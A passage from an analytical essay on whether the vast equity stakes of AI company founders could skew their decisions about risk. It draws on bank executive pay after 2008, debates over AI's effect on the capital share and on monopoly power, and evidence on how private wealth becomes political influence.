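The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) describes, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, or whether, as OpenAI argued in its defence, Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk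 said he would appeal. Even a full verdict would not have shown whether the prospect of wealth distorts decisions about risk, because the judge kept existential risk out of the trial. The journal is about the structure of a company, and nobody has produced a comparable document in which a founder weighs a fortune against the safety of a model.

Belief in the mission could also lead a founder to take large risks, even without any selfish motive. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's paper finds that faster growth alone justifies a one-time extinction risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, the figure would rise to 29%, because longer lives remain valuable to people who already have plenty of money. A founder who sincerely expects AI to cure most diseases might therefore risk everyone's life in the belief that everyone would benefit. The public might find that just as alarming,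 but taking away the founder's shares would not prevent it.

### What the bankers took home

There are too few AI companies, and too few disasters so far, for anyone to compare founders' stakes with the harm their companies have done. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists made this kind of comparison for banks, whose executives also stood to gain from risks borne partly by other people.

The Wall Street banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns until that January, got $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, lost $931 million on paper. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the banks' recklessness, since the executives lost so much of their own wealth when the banks failed.

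Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this against company filings. They took the five top executives that each bank named in 2007 and added up what those people had received since 2000, leaving out salaries. The table gives their totals in 2009 dollars.

| Five top executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
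| Share sales, net of purchases | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held on through those years lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains. The executives had sold shares every year, and on the available figures both teams sold more between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008. The banks had paid large bonuses for record profits and took none back when the profits turned into losses. Executives in that position could gain by raising short-term profits even if this made an eventual collapse more likely. Bebchuk and colleagues say this does not prove the incentive affected anyone's decisions, and that the executives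 would have sold everything in 2007 if they had known what was coming.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks. They calculated how much each chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price, based on holdings at the end of 2006, and compared this with the bank's performance in the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if such incentives protected shareholders. A stake larger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between banks) was associated with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Cash bonuses and the extra reward for volatility that comes with options made no clear difference.

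The chief executives did not see the crisis coming either. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million, and most sold no shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them had hedged. They conclude that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders, and that one cannot blame the crisis on poor alignment between the executives' interests and those of shareholders.

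These two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start counting at the end of 2006, by which time Fuld had already taken out more than $400 million. Both papers find that the executives kept a great deal of stock until it was too late, as one would expect if they believed in what they were doing. That counts against the idea that bankers cynically cashed out knowing the danger, but it fits ordinary error as well as it fits the idea that money makes people too optimistic.

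The finding most relevant to AI is that banks whose chief executives had the most to lose were not safer. This weakens the common reassurance that founders with most of their wealth in a company will look after it. Aligning a chief executive with shareholders also does little for depositors, taxpayers or anyone else. The incentives are far larger now. The average bank chief in the sample held shares worth $61.5 million, so a 1% rise in the share price added about $0.6 million to their value. At the price on 4 December 2026, the same rise would have added about $218 million to the value of Dario Amodei's shares. The bank finding is only a correlation, and nobody knows whether behaviour changes in proportion to the incentive, but it would be odd to assume that the effect disappears when the stakes are larger.

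The comparison with bankers who cashed out applies only partly to AI founders. Anthropic's founders sold enough shares in the offering to be rich for life whatever happens to the company. But they sold little more than 1% of their stakes, so they have hardly begun to cash out as Lehman's executives did for eight years. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest taking back bankers' pay after a failure. That could work for an AI company that caused a serious but limited accident, but not after human extinction. The AI case is also harder to excuse, because the bankers may never have thought about a collapse of the whole system, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned about the worst outcomes and gone ahead.

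### Employees with something to lose

Staff often know about a safety problem before anyone outside does, so it matters whether owning shares keeps them quiet. The clearest case is OpenAI, which for years asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and warned that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 over safety concerns, refused to sign even though his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the practice became public, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a statement in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots and accusing Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements.

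These people spoke out, so equity does not silence everyone. It's much harder to count those who signed and said nothing. All twelve had also left the company, and their cases may not reflect those of people who stayed. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff together threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. The crisis had put in doubt a pending sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees doubtless believed in Altman or feared for the company's work. But their threat also protected their money, which a threat to leave over safety would have put at risk.

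A stock market listing can discourage employees from warning about risks, but it can also make it easier for them to speak out. Suppose that an Anthropic employee had the average $44 million of stock at the offering and sold the 10% that the rules allowed on the first day. If a public warning then made the share price fall by 5%, this person would lose about $2 million on the rest. Once the restrictions end, though, an employee can sell, leave and say anything that confidentiality rules permit without needing another job. Newer staff have more reason to stay, because companies usually hand over promised shares in instalments and people who quit give up the remainder. If equity discourages warnings, people who have recently become free to sell should voice more criticism than those who still have large instalments to come. Nobody appears to have tested this. The evidence so far is a few individual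 stories from people who spoke out despite the money.

### A leader without shares

Even the head of an AI company who owned no stake in it would face pressure from rivals. Critics often treat such competition as a fault of markets, separate from anyone's greed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring by saying the company had to do it to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race.

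The simple model shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose that rivals will go ahead regardless, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that one more company joining raises the risk to 11%. With D at 5, the expected loss to that company's leader from joining is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The leader gains g only if there is no catastrophe, which has a probability of 89%, so joining is worthwhile whenever g is more than 0.056, equivalent to becoming about 6% richer. A good salary or a little prestige would be enough, so in this model the hope of $30 billion isn't needed to explain why a company stays in the race.

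Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is a poor way to test whether owning shares is the main cause of recklessness. Altman says that he owns no stake in OpenAI, while the heads of Anthropic own billions. If shares were the main cause, OpenAI should have been clearly the more cautious of the two, and few people would describe it that way. But even if Altman has no stake, he has large investments elsewhere, Brockman and much of the staff own shares, and investors who have put in billions want a return whoever is in charge.

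The argument from competition also depends on a belief about what rivals would do. In the example, joining looks harmless because the other companies are sure to go ahead. But if they would have held back had this company done so, joining raises the risk from zero to 11%, and its leader would need a g of about 0.62, or nearly twice the wealth, to make it worthwhile. It is hard to know whether rivals would respond to restraint, and a founder who will make billions by going ahead has a strong incentive to believe that they wouldn't.

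## Whether transformative AI concentrates wealth

The third premise, that the wealth stays concentrated, combines two claims. One is that AI moves income from workers to people who own assets such as shares, machines or land. The other is that AI moves wealth to the few people who own AI companies. A retiree with an index fund would gain from the first shift, but not if all the wealth went to the founders of a few AI companies.

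Transformative AI could enrich the founders of AI companies without enriching the owners of other assets, or the reverse. If AI companies competed so fiercely that they made hardly any profit, their founders' fortunes would shrink. But AI would be very cheap, so firms would replace workers sooner, and the owners of other assets might do very well.

### How capital gains on labour

Capital means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Its owners have historically received 20% to 40% of national income in developed countries, and recently as much as 44% of income in American business outside farming. These figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel that set off much of the current debate.

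Economists often describe production with the function

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. The important symbol is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. When competition pays capital and labour what each adds to output, the function implies that

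capital share / labour share = (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^r.

If σ is above 1, r is positive, and the capital share rises as capital per worker grows. If σ is below 1, r is negative and the capital share falls, because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. The table starts from a capital share of one third and adds capital with the number of workers fixed.

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
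| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 times as much | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If capital quadruples and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 2, output per worker rises by 78%, wages by 33%, and income from capital by 167%.

Most evidence so far puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. This is why they think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to argue in 2013 that the accumulation of capital had always driven inequality upwards. As the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to end this pattern,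 because machines that can do any job don't need workers to operate them.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reports a 2019 finding by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that the effects of worker-replacing AI on wages, unemployment and inequality can differ considerably, depending on the elasticities and on what governments do. In a later paper, which Trammell and Patel cite, Korinek and Stiglitz extended the argument to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their underused workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries can't catch up this way, and a country's income will depend on how much capital it started with.

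The table adds capital but holds technology fixed. Automation also changes which tasks machines can do, which can reduce wages directly. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States, using a model fitted to the rise in the capital share from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. In the textbook model, people save until the return on capital falls back to its old level, so workers eventually receive all the gains from automation. Moll and colleagues assume instead that families occasionally use up their whole fortune. Building up more capital then requires a permanently higher return, which goes to those who already have wealth.

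In the model, households in the lower half lose 5–10% of their income, and those between the 50th and 80th percentiles stay about where they were. Households near the bottom of the top 1% gain 20%, and the top 0.1% gain 55%. Under the textbook assumption, everyone would have gained between 10% and 18%. The model explains roughly 70% of the actual increase in inequality at the very top. A person at the threshold of the top 0.1% earned about 3.5 times as much as one at the threshold of the top 1% before the change, and about 4.5 times as much afterwards.

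The model compares two long-run states, and Moll and colleagues concede that it can't reproduce how quickly top incomes rose. High salaries also contributed more to top incomes in reality than in the model. The main difficulty in applying the model to transformative AI is that its routine automation raised productivity by only about 2%, so there was little gain to share. Transformative AI would raise productivity far more, so I expect the higher return to wealth to carry over better than the losses at the bottom.

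### How saving widens the gap

Once most income comes from capital, the wealth gap between families depends on how much of that income they reinvest. With a 10% return, a family that reinvests 90% of its returns grows 9% richer each year, and one that reinvests half grows 5% richer. After 30 years, the first family's wealth has multiplied by 13.3 and the second's by 4.3, so the ratio between them is 3.1 times what it was at the start.

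Wealthy families tend to save more. They also tend to earn higher returns, because they can pay for better advice and get into investments that are closed to small savers. If the thriftier family earned 12% while the other still earned 10%, the ratio would grow fivefold. Higher returns for everyone would also make the ratio grow faster. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If both families earned 30%, the ratio would grow about twentyfold in the same 30 years.

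Several things now slow the concentration of wealth. People with no capital can save from their wages, heirs waste fortunes, and new founders overtake old money. Full automation would eliminate wages, and perhaps human founders too if AI systems start the companies.

### Who already owns the shares

The starting point is very unequal. Trammell and Patel give these figures for shares in listed companies owned by American households in 2023:

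| Group, by wealth | Part of all household-owned shares |
| --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

An average member of the top 1% holds 2,700 times as much wealth as an average member of the bottom half. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the bottom half, and a modest house doesn't help an automated economy produce more.

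The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares. They suggest that the income figure could reach 0.95 after full automation (the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014), even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Differences in saving and returns would then push it higher, until nearly everything belonged to those who were richest at the time of the transition and saved the most afterwards.

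Trammell and Patel also worry that ordinary savers cannot invest in the fastest-growing companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Their example was Musk's xAI, which a pension saver couldn't invest in. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI, but most of Anthropic's gain so far came before the public could invest.

### What the critics of this forecast say

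In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but not that the share would therefore reach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, that outcome requires capital to grow without limit. Savers will keep adding capital only while the return covers both depreciation and their reward for waiting. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, lose value quickly because next year's model is better. If AI equipment depreciates by 30% a year and savers want 3%, new machines must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%. Rapid progress pushes the capital share up by making machines good substitutes for workers, but also limits it by making those machines obsolete sooner.

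This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income would fall to zero, but a much weaker reason to doubt that inequality would become extreme. If income from capital were divided as unequally as company shares are, the top 1% would receive 18% of national income from capital when the capital share is one third, and 43% when it is 80%. These figures are too high, because housing is also capital and more people own it, but the increase would be enormous whether or not labour kept the remaining 20%.

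Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts that people will run out of paid work. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that nobody could have imagined the jobs that replaced farm work. Thompson thinks people will keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people because those people are human. If so, σ could stay below 1 even with very capable machines. As machine-made goods became cheap, customers would spend more of their money on whatever still required a human, and the labour share might even rise.

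Trammell and Patel agree that this would follow if labour remained a bottleneck. They don't expect it to remain one, because an automated alternative only has to be good enough that customers don't shift their spending to the human version. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much people will pay for a human to do a job that a machine could do. Nobody has good evidence on that for machines this capable. Historical estimates of σ are of little help, since they are based on machines that needed operators.

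Thompson also asks whether inequality would matter if everyone had every material thing they wanted. The economist Tom Holden similarly argues that we should care about what people consume, not what they own. An owner who reinvests 90% of the income from a fortune doesn't eat much more than anyone else. Both arguments address concerns about living standards better than concerns about power, because a person can use wealth to influence others without consuming it.

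Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more radical objection in *Dos Capital*. He grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the premises describe an absurd world. They assume that humans remain in control of machines far more capable than themselves, that humans rather than AI systems own the capital, and that courts will protect a private claim to an entire galaxy. If AI systems could own property, they would presumably invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Mowshowitz may be right that this is the bigger danger, but his objection doesn't make the forecast wrong for a world in which people keep control, which is the only world where the founders' wealth would be a concern.

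### Laine's frozen society

Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI on the blog No Set Gauge, is more concerned with whether people could still become richer relative to others than with how large the gaps in wealth become. Scott Alexander restates the argument in the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* before replying to it. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, a poor person can no longer get rich through a job or a start-up. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays as it was when human work lost its value. AI shares may have made a few people extremely rich just before that point, and they or their descendants would stay that way.

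Laine adds that talent is currently hard to buy. Investors often can't recognise gifted people, who are scarce and may care more about their own projects than about pay. AI systems have none of these drawbacks, since anyone with enough money can run as many copies as they like. A poor but brilliant founder would lose their advantage over a rich and mediocre one.

Governments would also have less reason to help. A modern state needs educated workers to be strong, so those workers have been able to demand political influence and a share of the wealth. Laine thinks a state whose economy ran on AI could ignore them. Even his best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil, where people live very well but can achieve little outside their own social circle.

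This differs from Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which gaps keep widening because people save at different rates and earn different returns. If their assumptions are right, someone who starts near the top could still overtake a richer family that spends more. But a person with no wealth and no wage has nothing to save, so the two forecasts are much the same for that person.

Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, some of them deliberately far-fetched. AI might kill everyone or abolish property. People might spread through the galaxy and rarely meet anyone richer than themselves, or move into virtual worlds where they can have whatever they want. Antiques might be the only things still worth buying.

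He also considers whether large families would break up the fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each child inherits a quarter of the fortune and each grandchild a sixteenth. Alexander doubts that this would matter much, and the arithmetic supports him. At 9% a year, a fortune grows thirteenfold in 30 years, so each of the four children would inherit more than three times what the parent had at the start.

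He also replies that thrifty people could still rise. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saves half would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything would still have only the yearly payment. This shows that society wouldn't be frozen in every respect. But a billionaire would have $1 trillion by then, 40,000 times as much as the saver, which is the same ratio as when they invested.

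Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments will intervene. Voters who tolerate large fortunes because they think the economy needs entrepreneurs may not tolerate unemployed, immortal plutocrats. I think this is the strongest of the eight replies, but it requires voters to keep their power after they have lost their economic importance, which Laine doubts.

### Whether AI companies can keep what they earn

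Even if all of this happens, the founders of AI companies could do no better than other owners. They would become much richer than other owners only if their companies kept a good part of the value they create, and inventors usually don't. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to customers. Trammell and Patel cite the same work and give the example of railways, which benefited people who shipped goods more than they benefited the owners or engineers. Alexander mentions that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and the internet did not enrich Yahoo.

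If AI did $15 trillion of work a year for the company in Amodei's scenario and the company kept only 2% of that value, it would still make $300 billion a year, and a founder with a 1.3% stake could claim $3.9 billion of that. Nordhaus's 2% is an average, and some innovators keep much more. How much AI companies keep depends on whether they can protect their profits from competitors.

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that machine learning is one, because training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, also expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing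 that training costs are small compared with the market. By their rough figures for OpenAI, training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $5 billion a year, and revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. One company could serve that market for $6 billion and two for $7 billion, so a monopoly would be slightly cheaper, but the revenue would easily cover the costs of both companies.

However, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading companies' losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But a company that stopped investing would soon fall behind, so much of that spending is needed to stay at the frontier. If a rival had to match even half of the remaining $28 billion, a market of $13 billion could not support one such company, let alone two. Both the market and the spending have grown considerably since then.

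Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a competitor doesn't need to be at the frontier. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a better model trained for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research behind V3, but they reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could copy and run it. In December 2026 the best of these open-weight models were still only months behind the leading models.

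Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why it is cheap to follow the leading AI developer. The first is that better methods halve the cost of training a given model about every eight months. That alone is a modest saving for a close follower, who would still pay 59% of the original cost six months later. The second is that performance rises very slowly with computing power. If, for illustration, it rose with the tenth root, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a rival who spent a tenth as much as the leader would get 79% of the leader's performance.

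That helps the rival only if 79% is good enough. It may be enough for summarising an email, but a company that wants an AI agent to finish a day's programming has little use for one that fails partway through. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, even though they could have run slightly older open-weight models for the cost of the computing. They evidently thought the last few months of progress were worth a lot.

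### Prices, margins and the next few years

Prices for frontier models have still dropped quickly. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), with its more capable successor GPT-5, which cost $1.25 in August 2025. Lower prices do not prove that margins are thin, because the cost of running the models was also falling. The companies' accounts are more direct evidence. Anthropic's operating margin in the first half of 2026 was about −4%, or 10% excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. A growing monopolist might also lose money, but these accounts suggest that neither company can yet charge what it likes.

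The biggest company has not pulled away from its competitors either. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue is now similar to OpenAI's. Those who expected a monopoly thought that more users would provide more training data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think user data has mattered less since late 2024, when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Building good practice problems requires engineers more than users. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* also finds no lasting market power so far.

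Competition between laboratories may shift profits to their suppliers. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of that supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. If many laboratories with similar models must all buy from a few suppliers, the suppliers can keep much of what customers pay. But Google's own chips have begun to challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly. A company that owns its chips, data centres and models, as Google does, could do well whether the profits go to laboratories or suppliers.

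AI that does AI research is the biggest threat to the case for competition. A follower six months behind might stay six months behind, but if research went twice as fast, those six months would contain a year's progress at the old rate. The leader could also use its best model internally before releasing it, leaving rivals nothing to copy in the meantime. If only the leader had a model that could do AI research, its lead would grow. It is uncertain how far this could go. Ruan cites work by Tom Davidson, which finds that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

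Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have huge revenues, razor-thin margins and no monopoly power, and on balance reduce wealth inequality. Investors are betting on a different future. To justify a value of $1.3 trillion at 20 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need a profit of $65 billion. With a margin of 30%, that takes revenue of $217 billion, less than seven times its rate in the first half of 2026. With a margin of 5%, it takes $1.3 trillion, or 40 times that rate. If margins stay thin and revenue doesn't grow that much, the founders will lose most of their fortunes, except for the money from shares they have already sold.

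## How private wealth becomes political power

Extreme inequality can give the rich political power even if it does little harm to living standards in a rich enough world, as Thompson and Holden suggest it might. The rich can spend the money they never consume on politics, which is cheap compared with the largest fortunes. Political groups focused on AI spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic grows by the same amount when the company's share price rises 33 cents.

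If AI did most of the work, most households would live on government payments, and anyone who could steer the government could cut them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination, and argues that a servant with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind. Even households that lived comfortably on these payments could lose their say over which risks AI companies may take with everyone's lives.

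### How money becomes influence

American law limits how much a person can give to a candidate, but not to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns without coordinating with the candidate it supports. Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, and then spent several months leading an effort to cut the federal government. His election spending equals about 0.03% of his fortune in December 2026, the same fraction as $65 for a household with $200,000.

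The advertisements need not mention what the donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". It can also be hard to tell who paid. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

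A super PAC can influence politicians without spending money in their races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from other lawmakers' fear that it would target them too. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won anyway, so the threat is now less frightening.

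Donations can also help people get meetings with officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A campaigning group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told this. Such meetings give donors a chance to lobby, but don't guarantee a change in the law.

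Lobbyists give busy officials research, arguments and draft text. AI lobbyists have an unusual advantage because the companies they represent know things about their models that nobody in government does. Lobbying does not always work. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had lobbied for it. But companies can also approach the president. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, describes how AI companies and their leaders gave millions to Trump's inauguration. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused, though the gifts may not have been the reason, since Trump already favoured light regulation.

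Owning a newspaper or a social network gives a rich person some control over what the public hears. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, and his company xAI later built its chatbot, Grok, into the site. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Nobody has shown that Musk ordered the change, but the episode made clear how easily someone inside a company can change what millions of people read.

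Governments may also come to depend on a company for growth or defence. Amodei observes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of large technology companies. He thinks this explains why the companies are reluctant to criticise the government and why the government has so strongly opposed regulating AI. In defence, the usual example is from 2022, when Musk refused to switch on SpaceX's satellite internet near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, and so made a military decision for a country at war.

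Workers have long been able to limit the political power of private wealth by refusing to work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, a few resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Google could have ignored the protest if AI systems had been doing its engineering.

### Amodei's argument, and a version without villains

In his essay, Amodei extends this last point from one company to a whole country, arguing that democracy works partly because the economy needs the population. Laine makes much the same point about states that need educated workers.

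Few politicians dare to cut pensions, even though retired people do no paid work. This seems to be a counterexample, but retired people have allies in the workers who support them or expect to retire themselves. A population without any workers would have no such allies.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a better test, since their governments need their citizens' labour much less. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), compared countries with their own past, using records from as early as 1800, and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Losing the need for labour may therefore do more to prevent a democracy from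 forming than to destroy an established one.

Amodei argues that AI could make most people unnecessary to the economy, because he expects it eventually to do everything they can do. If Albrecht is right that labour would keep 20% or 30% of national income, workers would also keep some leverage, since a strike by people who produce a fifth of the economy's output would still do economic damage.

In the last step of the argument, a small group with enormous wealth effectively controls government policy, and ordinary citizens cannot resist because they have no economic leverage. At that point, Amodei writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". Losing economic leverage would not be enough to cause this, because people without jobs would still have votes. The wealthy would also need to sway those votes or make them irrelevant, so the argument depends on how effectively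 money can influence policy.

Amodei worries that this is already starting to happen. His evidence is that the government depends on AI companies for growth, but that could be true even if workers had lost nothing. Workers still have most of their bargaining power because the economy still needs them.

Amodei's first remedy is for companies to stay out of such alliances. He describes Anthropic as a policy actor, not a political one, and points out that its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it openly disagreed with the government. That shows only that speaking up need not ruin a company during a boom. The distinction between policy and politics is also hard to maintain. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit linked to one of the two main AI super PAC networks. The company stipulated that none of its money could be spent on elections,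 according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but Amodei himself gave $1 million to the network.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of power that could happen without anyone intending it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems need people to take part. If companies replace their staff with AI because their rivals have done so, the government will get more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, so it will have less reason to listen to voters. Officials might also begin to leave decisions to AI because it is faster, and AI might produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Each choice would make sense to whoever made it, but together they would leave people with less and less influence, and the process may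 become impossible to reverse.

The owners could also lose power in this account. A founder who lets AI run the company because it makes better decisions keeps the shares but gives up much of the control. Policy would increasingly follow the wishes of the very rich if Amodei is right, but would eventually stop following anyone's if Kulveit and colleagues are right. A ceiling on personal wealth would directly address Amodei's worry but do little about companies and governments that hand over decisions to AI under competitive pressure.

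Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to notice or stop their loss of influence, because a country or company that refused to use AI would fall behind those that did, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in others. For instance, voters who depend on AI for their news may be slower to see what is happening to their government.

### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in a Delphi study. In this kind of study, participants give anonymous judgements over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. The specialists put the expected severity of "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" by 2030 at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. This was the fourth highest score, but only 0.02 points below the three risks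 above it.

Experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. They estimated that sensible, cost-effective countermeasures would reduce the chance to 11%, a cut of about 40%, compared with almost 60% for the risk from competition between developers. One participant called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that build AI are best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts chose their three biggest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

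These figures are less alarming than they sound. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or worldwide authoritarian rule, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Musk lost in the two days after the midterms. The category also combines inequality with oligarchy, so an expert who feared only inequality could still have scored it highly. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as summaries of belief, not as measured frequencies.

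### Whether money already buys policy

The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, such as tax cuts and new welfare rules, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people with a middle income and people at the 90th income percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

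The table shows how much the predicted chance of adoption rises as each group moves from its strongest opposition to its strongest support. A value of 1 would mean the chance rises from 0% to 100%.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | With the other two held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

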